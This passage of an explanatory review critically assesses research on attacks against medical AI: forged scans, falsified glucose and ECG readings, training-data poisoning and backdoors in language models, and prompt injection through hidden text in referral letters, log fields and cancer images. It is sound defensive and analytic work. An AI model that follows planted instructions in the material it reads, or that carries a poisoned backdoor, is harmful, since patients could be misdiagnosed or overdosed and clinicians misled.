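Mirsky and colleagues tested one simpler alternative, automatically pasting a real nodule from one scan into another. A radiologist identified all ten of these forgeries, which had cut airways, mismatched noise and visible borders, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The researchers contrast this with their GAN, which they say succeeds nearly every time. The GAN probably produces better forgeries, but this comparison exaggerates its advantage, because the radiologist in the pasting test knew that some scans were forged, while the GAN's near-perfect record comes from readers who didn't. Among readers who knew, only 60% of the cancers added by the GAN fooled them.

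Mirsky and colleagues argue that tampering has to run automatically because the archive may have no internet connection and a radiologist may read a scan as soon as it arrives. Their software does this in milliseconds per scan. These constraints are a good reason not to edit images by hand, but malware could also swap two patients' files automatically. Altering many images also attracts attention, because a model that suddenly called nearly every chest X-ray normal would soon look broken.

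A doctor who submits another patient's photograph has no innocent explanation if an auditor recognises it. Small changes to a borderline image are harder to prove from the image alone, but adding computed noise is still overt fraud, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 article, and comparison with a protected original would reveal it. A convenient camera angle is much easier to defend. The evidence for this argument comes from billing, where doctors already prefer ambiguous adjustments to open lies, and not from any test of whether auditors can recognise manipulated images.

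**Insiders with a financial motive.** The objection about access is weaker for a clinic that files its own claims, because it doesn't have to break into an archive. The motive is well documented. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud at $250 billion, and their preprint cites a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson conceded that attacks on imaging systems weren't very realistic yet, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading models for approvals. He expected that to change, and thought that many doctors who would refuse to send a fake image would be comfortable rotating a real one or choosing the most favourable of several they had taken.

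## Falsifying sensor readings and patient records

Many medical models use measurements such as glucose levels, heart traces and laboratory results. Some of these arrive every few minutes from devices that patients wear at home. An attacker who can't reach the model may still be able to change the measurements it receives. Researchers call this false data injection, and it can happen at a sensor, in another device or on the link between them.

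### How false readings reach a secure model

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) uses DreaMed Advisor Pro, an FDA-approved diabetes app, as its example. In such a system, the glucose monitor sends its readings to a phone over Bluetooth, and the app forwards them to a cloud server that runs the forecasting model.

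The app's developer can secure the server, but other companies make the monitor, the phone and the insulin pump, and patients use different combinations. DreaMed's app worked with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and every approved conventional meter, so its developer could hardly foresee the weaknesses of each patient's combination of devices.

Minor weaknesses can also combine. An attacker who can alter glucose readings could use a second flaw, one that only lets them read data on the phone, to learn the patient's meal times and insulin doses and choose false readings that fit them. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that manufacturers underestimate such risks when they assess each device on its own.

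### The glucose case study

Elnawawy and colleagues classify a glucose level of 80 to 125 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as normal. They classify a level as high if it exceeds 125 when the patient is fasting, or 180 two hours after a meal. Their attacker wants the model to forecast a high level when the real one is normal or low, so that the app recommends insulin the patient doesn't need. An insulin overdose can lower glucose to a life-threatening level.

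The attacker can change the continuous monitor's readings by exploiting a known weakness in Bluetooth that lets someone intercept and alter what two devices send each other. The patient enters finger-prick results, meals and insulin doses by hand, and the attacker can read these on the phone but not change them.

The experiment that Elnawawy and colleagues set out altered recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes, although they describe this as a demonstrated attack on the Bluetooth link. Because DreaMed doesn't disclose how its model works, the experiment instead attacked a public neural network that other researchers had built to forecast glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. It used one version for each patient and one trained on all six. Without an attack, the typical error of the forecasts was about 18 mg/dL.

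The table shows the share of forecasts that the attack pushed into the high range, for the patients on whom it worked least often and most often.

| Real level | Forecast counts as high above | Least affected patient | Most affected patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 mg/dL (fasting) | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | 180 mg/dL (after a meal) | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | 125 mg/dL (fasting) | 72.4% | 100% |
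| Low | 180 mg/dL (after a meal) | 28.0% | 100% |

The false readings were themselves high, which makes these rates less surprising. The researchers limited the false values to 125–499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and 180–499 mg/dL after a meal. The model forecast high glucose because its input showed high glucose, and a conventional program that relied on the same sensor would probably have made the same mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the system's dependence on its sensor than of a new weakness introduced by machine learning.

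It also suggests that an attacker may not need much technique. The software that chose the false readings ranked them with a loss function, which requires outputs from the model or a surrogate. Someone who controls the link could send high readings without those outputs.

The public model only forecasts glucose, so it is an inference that a wrong forecast would lead to a dangerous injection. If an app recommended one unit of insulin for every 50 mg/dL by which the forecast exceeds 100 mg/dL, a false forecast of 200 would lead to a dose of two units, meant to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL. For someone whose real level is 75, that could be fatal. A commercial app may cap its doses or account for recent insulin, and the experiment couldn't show whether such safeguards would have prevented the overdose.

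### What a body could produce

Altered network traffic has to obey the rules of its protocol. Similarly, falsified medical data has to be physiologically plausible, meaning that a living patient and a working sensor could produce it. Elnawawy and colleagues enforced this only by restricting values to a range, with an upper limit of 499 because that was the highest reading in their dataset. A jump from 75 to 300 in five minutes would pass that test, since both values are within the range.

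A slightly better check limits how fast readings may change. If $g_t$ is the current reading, $g_{t-1}$ the one before and $\Delta t$ the minutes between them, the app accepts the new reading only if

$$|g_t - g_{t-1}| \le r\,\Delta t .$$

If $r = 3$ mg/dL per minute (an illustrative value, not a clinical limit) and readings arrive every five minutes, each reading may differ from the last by at most 15 mg/dL. The app would reject the jump to 300, but an attacker could still move the reading from 75 to 180 in seven steps of 15. With the check in place, this change would take 35 minutes, during which the patient might notice that something is wrong.

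Lowering $r$ would slow the attacker further, but the app would then reject more genuine readings, starting with the fastest rises and falls, which a person with diabetes most needs to know about. The formula also has to allow a larger change after a gap in the data.

An app could also compare glucose with other data. A steep rise with no recorded meal is suspicious, but people forget to enter meals, and illness can raise glucose too. Exact arithmetic links the features of a network flow, but two patients can respond differently to the same meal, so a plausibility check on patient data can only estimate how unusual a reading is.

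An attacker can also time a change so that it looks normal. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Tosun and colleagues in which the attacker alters glucose readings at mealtimes, through the radio link between the meter and the controller that sets the dose. Glucose normally rises after a meal, so a simple limit on the rate of change would be least useful then. Tosun and colleagues also proposed a way to detect the attack.

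### Heart traces, from stored recordings to an electrode

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time. Recorders typically take more than 300 samples a second, so an attacker can spread a small change over thousands of numbers, much as in an image. But doctors know the shape of the trace well. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) concluded that image attacks can't be applied directly to ECGs, because ECGs look different from images and change over time.

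The best-known study is *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2020). These researchers are not the group that attacked the Kitsune detector. Their 2019 preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, gives the method. They attacked a neural network that had won a public competition for classifying recordings of 9 to 60 seconds from a single-lead ECG, the kind that a smartwatch can take. The network sorted recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke), other rhythms and noise, with about 88% accuracy.

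Projected gradient descent, the multi-step attack that researchers had used on medical images, left square steps in the trace that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues therefore replaced each point of the change with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta \circledast K_i .$$

Here $x$ is the original trace, $\theta$ is the raw change, and each $K_i$ is a set of weights that averages $\theta$ over 5 to 19 neighbouring samples. With equal weights over three samples, for example, a spike of 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 becomes 0, 2, 2, 2, 0. The attack searches for the $\theta$ that does the most damage after this smoothing.

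The newer attack changed the network's diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that it had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered traces with their originals and, on average, judged that both traces showed the same type of rhythm in all but 3.5 pairs. They correctly identified the altered trace 62% of the time, compared with 95% for the older attack and the 50% expected from guessing.

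The smoothing makes the altered traces plausible to a doctor, but an attacker may not be able to produce them at a sensor. The method needs full access to the model and computes a change tailored to a finished recording. Someone who adds a signal at the electrode has to do so before he knows what the next heartbeat will look like. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports that the researchers thought the attack would be hard to repeat on a real device. The method better fits an attacker who can edit stored files, and two of the motives that Han, Hu and colleagues suggest, skewing insurance claims and biasing clinical trials, would suit such a person.

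Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, tried an attack on a real electrode. Their target classified individual heartbeats, and they wanted it to find abnormal beats in a healthy person. They needed one short pulse that would work on any heartbeat, wherever in the beat it landed. The pulse also had to survive the filter that removes very low and very high frequencies, and it couldn't be so tall that the software would count it as an extra heartbeat. They chose the pulse $b$ that maximises

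$$\mathbb{E}_{h,s}\big[\log P(y_t \mid h + T(b; s))\big] - \lambda \sum_f |M(f)\,F(f; b)| .$$

The first part is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the target class $y_t$ when $T$ places the pulse at a random position $s$ in a random heartbeat $h$. In the second part, $F(f; b)$ is the strength of the pulse at frequency $f$, and $M(f)$ is 1 for frequencies that the filter removes and 0 for all others. This lowers the score of a pulse with energy at frequencies the filter would remove, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

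In simulation, one type of pulse made the classifier mistake 65.4% of heartbeats for premature beats from the upper part of the heart, and another made it mistake 56.2% for premature beats from the lower part. The researchers then attached an electrode to a healthy volunteer's chest and connected a signal generator between the electrode and the classifier. In each two-minute trial, they injected 40 pulses in time with the heart. Over ten trials, the first type produced an average of about five additional false beats per trial and the second about three, so the success rates fell to roughly 12% and 8%.

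Even the five are hard to interpret, because the classifier already reported an average of 11.6 premature upper-heart beats in this healthy volunteer without any attack. The attack raised that to 16.4. Ono and colleagues suggest that the generator fitted the pulses to the heartbeats imprecisely, and that a pulse that lands on a natural peak alters the trace too much.

The researchers had full knowledge of the model and a wired connection, and they acknowledge that a specialist viewing the trace would notice the noise. They consider hospital staff the most likely attackers, because staff may have access to both the device and information about the model, and could profit from unnecessary procedures. But someone who can wire a generator into the line could also play back a recording of an abnormal heart, without knowing anything about the model. A patient who wants a false diagnosis could put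 the device on someone else. A computed pulse is better than these methods only if it keeps the patient's own trace looking normal, which this one did not do.

### Systems with several sensors, and stored records

Using several sensors on one patient should make the readings harder to falsify, because they have to agree. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) simulated a system with eight devices, including a blood-pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor, a glucose monitor and a smartwatch. The system's models sorted patients into 11 states, such as high blood pressure, exercise or a heart attack.

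The most effective attack lowered a decision tree's accuracy by 32 percentage points, from 90%. Making a model give a particular wrong answer was much harder. The best method succeeded 20.4% of the time, against a neural network. When the researchers allowed only small changes, within what they call a 10% threshold, two of the attack methods never produced the chosen answer. Success also fell when the researchers removed devices from the system. With three removed, including the glucose and oxygen sensors, the best success rate was 8.2%.

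Someone who controlled a device could send many of these false values, but the simulation can't show whether they would be plausible in combination. Newaz and colleagues took the measurements from separate public databases, so a row presumably combines one person's glucose with another's breathing. A model trained on such rows can't learn how one person's signals vary together, and a real system might reject combinations that this one accepted. The researchers changed the data in software and didn't tamper with any device.

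Attacks on patient records need no sensor. *Identify susceptible locations in medical records via adversarial attacks on deep predictive models* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018), an early example mentioned by Newaz and colleagues, searches a patient's measurements over time for the places where a change most affects a model's prediction. The location matters because an attacker would want to edit as little of the record as possible. If six measurements are taken every hour for two days, a gradient attack that shifts all of them slightly would require 288 edits, each of which might contradict a laboratory report or a nurse's note, but a change to one or two results might pass as a typing error.

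To make that change, the attacker needs permission to edit the record, or a stolen password. A computed change is easier to make to a record than to a live heart trace, because the attacker doesn't have to act in real time or get a signal past a filter. The same search could also help a hospital decide which results staff should confirm before relying on a prediction.

### Eleven of fifteen authorised devices

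Mitra and colleagues report that 11 of 15 machine-learning devices authorised by the FDA were susceptible to false data, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. For each device, they identified the type of model, looked for published attacks on that type, and searched for known weaknesses in the equipment that supplies its data, but they did not attack the device itself. The 11 appear to be those for which they found a specific weakness, such as a flaw in a phone's operating system or in a compatible glucose meter.

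The researchers had to guess what kind of model some devices used, and they mark at least seven of the 15 as best guesses. An earlier review of 20 devices by Elnawawy and colleagues, which shares most of its authors with this one, names different algorithms for three of the same diabetes products. The attack listed for one of them, an insulin-dosing system called d-Nav, comes from research on coordinating charging in electricity grids. That attack fooled a model of the same general type, which is weak evidence that d-Nav, with its own inputs and safety limits, could be fooled too.

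The weaknesses in the equipment are better documented, but not every user has them. One system that looks for diabetic eye disease uses photographs from a camera that came with a Windows 7 computer, which had a known flaw. A clinic that has replaced the computer no longer has that problem. The count also doesn't show that the other four devices are safe. Mitra and colleagues list only a Bluetooth or internet connection for those devices, but one of them is a glucose-monitoring system that uses Bluetooth, like the system in the case study.

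The 15 also aren't a random sample of the more than 1,000 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024. About three quarters of the authorised devices process radiological images, but five of the 15 are for managing diabetes. The figure supports only the narrower conclusion that attackers could have gained access to many of the products examined through connected equipment.

### At home and on the ward

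Patients mostly use glucose apps and personal heart monitors without continuous medical supervision. In the case study, a patient could have exposed the false readings with a finger-prick test, but nothing on the screen would have prompted him to take one, because the sensor and the forecast would both have shown high glucose. If a pump acts on the readings automatically, he may receive the insulin before he feels unwell. Mitra and colleagues write that the automated insulin systems on sale in 2025 didn't yet use machine learning, but a false reading can also cause a conventional dosing program to give the wrong dose.

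A nurse on a hospital ward can compare the monitor with the patient. If the monitor shows a dangerous heart rhythm in someone who is sitting up and talking, she can feel the pulse, attach another monitor or send a blood sample to the laboratory. An attacker would have to falsify several signals consistently to deceive her for long.

Supervision helps less when staff have little time or nothing to compare a result with. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that patients with the same condition vary widely, and that in an emergency staff may have no earlier measurements for the patient. One system they list monitors the nervous system during spinal surgery. They rate a wrong output from it as potentially fatal, because the surgeon might not have time to question it.

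Hospitals usually spend more on security than a patient can at home, but their devices are shared, so one compromised device can affect many people. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. An attacker must be nearby to exploit some weaknesses, and in a hospital that attacker could be an insider. Attackers can exploit other weaknesses over the internet, wherever the patient is.

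In either setting, people are likely to assume that a false reading comes from a fault, because faults are common. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse-event reports for machine-learning medical devices from 2015 to 2024, and about 61% concerned poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed findings. In one recall of more than 126,000 units, a glucose app could record the same reading twice. A patient or nurse who suspects a fault may repeat the measurement with another device, which would expose a false reading whatever its cause. But replacing the sensor won't help if someone is changing the readings on the phone or the radio link.

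## Poisoning medical training data

False training data can cause a model to make errors about every patient it later assesses, whereas a false glucose reading affects its output for only one. The attacker needs a way to add or change training data, but doesn't need to be near the patients or have access to the finished model. How an attacker can tamper with the data depends on the kind of model.

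### Who can add to the data

Developers pretrain a large language model on a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example questions and answers. Models that analyze scans are trained on hospital archives or on image collections that several institutions share. Hospitals can also use federated training, as makers of connected devices do, and exchange parameter updates instead of patients' records.

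| Training data | Who can add to it | Who decides what the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who can publish a page or edit a wiki | The language model's developer |
| Shared image collections | Contributing hospitals and researchers | The collection's curators, then each developer who uses it |
| Hospital records | Clinicians, technicians and clerical staff; patients, through what they tell them | The hospital or supplier that trains the model |
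| Fine-tuning sets | Staff and contractors who write or rate answers | Whoever adapts the model |
| Federated training | Each hospital, through its own data and updates | Each hospital for its data, the server's operator for how to combine the updates |

The web is the most open of these routes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the short units into which software splits text. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

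The other routes mostly require a job or a contract. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who can add to hospital data in their normal work. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an attacker could become one, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this possibility less.

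### Misinformation in 0.001% of the text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack through web text by replacing part of The Pile, a public pretraining dataset, with AI-written medical misinformation and training models on the result. They found an effect even when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the tokens. In one test at that level, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, an average of 500 tokens per article.

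The researchers measured harm by how often the models completed adversarial prompts with harmful text. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, such completions increased by 4.8% at the 0.001% poisoning level. If this is a relative increase, a model that gave 20 harmful answers to 100 prompts would give about 21 after poisoning. If it means percentage points, the model would give about 25. The effect is modest in both cases. Carew's summary for physicians gives a P value of 0.038, which means that a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the poisoning had no effect. He also calls the use of a single training dataset a significant limitation.

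The attack had no trigger, so the attacker couldn't choose which patients it affected. Such an attack would suit someone who wants to spread doubt about vaccines, but not someone who wants to harm a particular person. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the misinformation didn't cover.

Standard medical benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones. Alber and colleagues therefore built a check that compares the medical claims in a model's answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five of its warnings was false. In ordinary use, where harmful answers are presumably rarer than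 in the test, false warnings would make up a larger share of all warnings. The check might also flag correct advice about treatments newer than the database's last update.

Alber and colleagues didn't poison a commercial model. NYU Langone's account of the study describes how an attacker might try to poison one, by publishing false articles in time for a scheduled collection of web pages and hiding them in a page's code, where visitors wouldn't see them. It also says the researchers injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the paper's abstract describes only the simulated attack on The Pile.

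### Fine-tuning a model to give bad advice

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, studied an attacker who fine-tunes a model and then distributes it. The attacker controls the whole fine-tuning set, so he doesn't have to hide poisoned data from a curator. A hospital could download such a model from a public site.

The researchers used summaries of 1,200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each note, they had a model write one normal and one harmful answer to each of three questions. In the harmful answers, the model advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding), or ordered a list of unnecessary tests. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4 and six open models on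 either the normal or the harmful answers. The table shows how often four of the models made each recommendation after each type of fine-tuning.

| Model | Recommends the vaccine | Recommends the dangerous drug combination | Orders an ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5%, then 20.4% | 0.5%, then 60.2% | 49.5%, then 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5%, then 2.5% | 1.0%, then 77.1% | 19.9%, then 77.1% |
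| Llama-3.3 70B | 100%, then 12.9% | 5.5%, then 94.5% | 36.3%, then 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model | 88.6%, then 2.5% | 1.5%, then 74.1% | 23.9%, then 84.6% |

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of harmful answers in the fine-tuning set. The models' behaviour worsened as the share rose, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at about 75%, or about 750 harmful answers with 1,000 training notes. They conclude that the attack needs a substantial number of poisoned samples, and that attacking complex medical tasks takes a higher share than attacking the simpler tasks in earlier research.

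Scores on medical question sets changed much less than the advice did. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o for each task and tested it on three such sets, which gave nine comparisons between a clean and a poisoned version. The poisoned version scored lower in six and higher in three. The largest drop, from 67.7% to 61.2%, was for the drug task on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The drop is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it probably isn't chance. But a clean version trained on the test-ordering task scored 61.6% on the same questions, so someone who had only the poisoned model couldn't tell from its score that anything was wrong.

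Fine-tuning on harmful answers changed the parameters of Llama-3.3 more than fine-tuning on normal answers did, but a hospital comparing parameters would also need a clean version of the model to know what size of change to expect. Rewording the questions made the poisoned GPT-4o give fewer harmful answers, but the effect was much smaller when the attacker had also trained the model on reworded questions.

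### Whether a few hundred samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues, who reviewed 41 security studies, make the much stronger claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model however large its training set is, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. In *Veneno digital*, a newspaper article about the review, Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues wrote that slipping 100 to 500 manipulated images into a database of millions would be enough.

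The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents comes from Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of gibberish.

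With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixth of the share in Alber and colleagues' experiment.

The larger models were also trained on more text, which diluted the poisoned examples, but their ability to learn from fewer examples may have offset this. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results. In fine-tuning experiments, they taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data, and the same was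 true for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This is strong evidence for simple, triggered backdoors in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. One likely reason is that the trigger doesn't occur in ordinary text, so adding more clean text doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently. Misinformation about vaccines has to compete with correct statements, and a larger training set contains more of those. Alber and colleagues' projection for LLaMA 2, which TechSpot quotes, assumes that misinformation has to grow with the training set, from 2,000 articles for 100 billion tokens to 40,000 for two trillion. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. This may also explain why Yang and colleagues needed so many harmful answers, since their attack had no trigger and the normal answers in a mixed set taught the model the opposite.

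Abtahi and colleagues open their review with a hypothetical radiology case in which an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, or 0.025%. The resulting model misses early lung cancers mainly in certain demographic groups, and nobody notices for years. Abtahi and colleagues say that their scenarios are projections rather than documented incidents.

Souly and colleagues' result doesn't establish that the radiology attack would work. They tested only text, and in the radiology case the trigger is the patient's demographic group, which clean images also include. Abtahi and colleagues cite research showing that models can recognise a patient's race from scans, so a model could in principle learn this trigger. But if the million images included 2,000 correctly labelled cancers from the targeted group, those cancers would outnumber the poisoned images eight to one.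 In Chathoth and Lee's experiments on network detectors, attacks that relabelled data without a trigger had to change at least 15% of the labels. A small artificial mark would be closer to the trigger phrase in the language-model experiment, but the attacker would also have to put the mark on each victim's scan. If a radiologist labels the images, a technician who adds them may not control the labels.

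The studies that Abtahi and colleagues cite for images give the claim little further support. For the type of network used to read most scans, they cite BadNets, a 2019 study of backdoors, and describe the test conditions mainly as general image benchmarks. For vision transformers, a newer design, they cite a 2018 paper, although the design dates from 2020. They also explain the fixed number by repetition. If training goes through the data three to five times, 250 poisoned images produce 750 to 1,250 exposures. But the clean images are repeated equally often, so the proportion of poisoned images stays the same.

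### Hospitals that train a model together

Abtahi and colleagues describe a federated network in which one malicious hospital among 20 to 50 makes a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers. Targeting rare cancers helps the attacker because the other hospitals have few examples from which the model could learn to classify them correctly.

Abtahi and colleagues again estimate 250 samples for language models fine-tuned in this way, with a success rate of at least 60%. But they cite a study by Wan and colleagues of ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. According to Souly and colleagues, that study used about 100 poisoned examples to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. The study doesn't show what happens when a server combines a poisoned update with clean ones.

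An oversized update may stand out, as it would in a shared network detector, and some servers use aggregation rules that limit any one participant's influence. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past such rules by keeping their updates within the normal range. These attacks are evidence that the rules aren't a complete defence, but they don't show that a fixed number of samples is enough to poison a model, because the attackers altered the updates directly.

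### Getting past curation, retraining and clinical tests

Someone who publishes poisoned text on the web rarely knows which pages a developer will collect or how the developer will filter them. Gibberish like that in Souly and colleagues' experiment is probably easier to filter out than a fluent article with false claims. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using sources with more human moderation and recording where each dataset came from and how its developers filtered it. The paper acknowledges that pretraining collections are too large for experts to check in full.

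An attacker can respond by publishing more. Alber and colleagues estimated that the 40,000 articles for LLaMA 2 would cost less than $100 to generate. That doesn't include getting them into the training set, which is likely to be harder. The estimate for Wikipedia suggests that it is possible, since 0.27% of a collection is 270 times the share that Alber and colleagues used.

Later training may weaken the effect of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues gave a partly trained model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full process that turns a model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in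 which backdoors survived three standard methods of safety training, and conclude that a hospital can't count on fine-tuning to repair a compromised model. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't mean that a few hundred documents on the web would still affect the product a hospital buys.

A hospital can test the model on its own cases before using it. This should catch the models that Yang and colleagues poisoned, because a pharmacist would soon notice one that prescribed ibuprofen with warfarin to most patients. A backdoor with a rare trigger is much harder to find, as in a network detector. Goh and colleagues recommend benchmarks with complex, multistep cases, arguing that a poisoned model's faulty reasoning is more likely to show there. This is plausible for misinformation, which can affect any answer on the subject, but less convincing for a backdoor, because the model reasons normally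 until the trigger appears.

### Whether privacy rules hide the attack

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. In their example, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software that writes up consultations adds these descriptions to the patients' medical records, and the hospitals later train models on those records. Each visit looks genuine, so detecting the pattern would require comparing many patients' records, perhaps across several hospitals. US and European privacy rules make hospitals reluctant to do this. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000 in total, but they have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent.

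The review also acknowledges that both sets of rules allow hospitals to process data for legitimate security purposes, and it describes the difficulties as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". The newspaper article leaves out this concession and says that the law restricts the kind of analysis that detection needs.

The argument is strongest for federated training, where the participants deliberately keep their records from one another. If one of 50 hospitals, each with 20,000 images, contributes 250 poisoned ones, those make up 1.25% of that hospital's data but only 0.025% of the total, so the best place to look for them is inside the hospital. If the hospital itself is malicious, the others can look for poisoning only in its updates and in the shared model's behavior.

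Privacy rules matter less when one organisation has already collected the data, because its own staff can examine the training set. But Abtahi and colleagues say that well-made poisoned samples pass all standard quality checks. If so, access to more records wouldn't be enough to expose them. The researchers' estimate that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months is based on expert judgement, not measurements from real attacks. Hospitals could compare a model's error rates for different patient groups without exchanging individual records. This might reveal the missed cancers in the radiology case, but for a rare disease it could take years to collect enough cases.

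## Hidden instructions to language models in hospitals and security centres

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in the material a language model is given to process, such as a clinical note or a log of network events, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. The attacker doesn't need to change the model's training data. The software that runs the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the material into one long text. The model has learned to follow instructions, but it can't reliably distinguish its developer's from a stranger's.

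Prompt injection needs no gradients, surrogate model or repeated queries, because the attacker only has to write a sentence in English. Goh and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the user types the malicious instructions, from indirect injection, in which the model reads them in a web page, an email or an imported clinical note. Indirect injection is harder for a hospital or a company to notice, because the user who asks for a summary is honest and doesn't know the instructions are there.

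### From planted text to a human decision

Suppose a patient wants an earlier appointment for a sore knee. Before uploading his referral letter to the hospital's website, he adds a line in white type asking for any summary to describe the knee as rapidly getting worse. The line is invisible on the screen, but the hospital's software extracts all the text and passes it to a language model. The model includes the false claim in its summary, and a nurse with forty referrals to sort moves the patient up the list. She would see no mention of a rapid decline if she opened the letter, but the hospital bought the software so that she wouldn't have to open every letter.

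An attacker can get text to a security centre's language model by including it in network traffic. Suppose a student scans a company's public website out of curiosity. Each request has a user agent field, which normally names the program sending it. The student sets this field to "monthly link check, approved by web team", which is a false explanation but contains no instructions to the model. The scan raises an alert. A language model processes the alert and the log entries behind it, and its report describes the scan as an approved monthly link check. The analyst closes the alert without calling the web team.

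### Text hidden in medical images

Models that read both images and text can also follow instructions written inside a picture. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images of 18 confirmed and clearly visible cancers, including CT slices, ultrasound images and photographs of melanoma. They asked four models to describe each image, and planted text telling the model to name the organ but say it looked healthy. They put the text in the typed request, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it, and ran 594 attacks.

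| Model | Cancers missed, no planted text | Cancers missed, planted text | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate is the increase in missed cancers, although the reported figure for Claude 3 Opus is slightly lower than the difference between its two columns. Even without an attack, the four models missed between a sixth and two fifths of the cancers, so they weren't fit to read scans alone. Newer models have since replaced them.

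Making the text hard for people to see sometimes made it hard for the model to detect too. Dark grey letters on a black background worked about as well as visible text against GPT-4o and Reka Core. They worked less well than visible text against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had no apparent effect on Claude 3 Opus, which missed only 14% of the cancers.

The attacker needs access to the image or to the request sent with it. Clusmann and colleagues point out that patients often bring scans from outside clinics on unprotected discs, so someone could add the text before the image enters the hospital, which is easier than breaking into the hospital's archive. The attacker can also use the same sentence on every scan. But the text doesn't cover the tumour, so a radiologist who looks at the scan can still see the disease, as with an imperceptible perturbation.

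Simple countermeasures mostly failed. Adding a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't significantly help the other models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation didn't help those models either.

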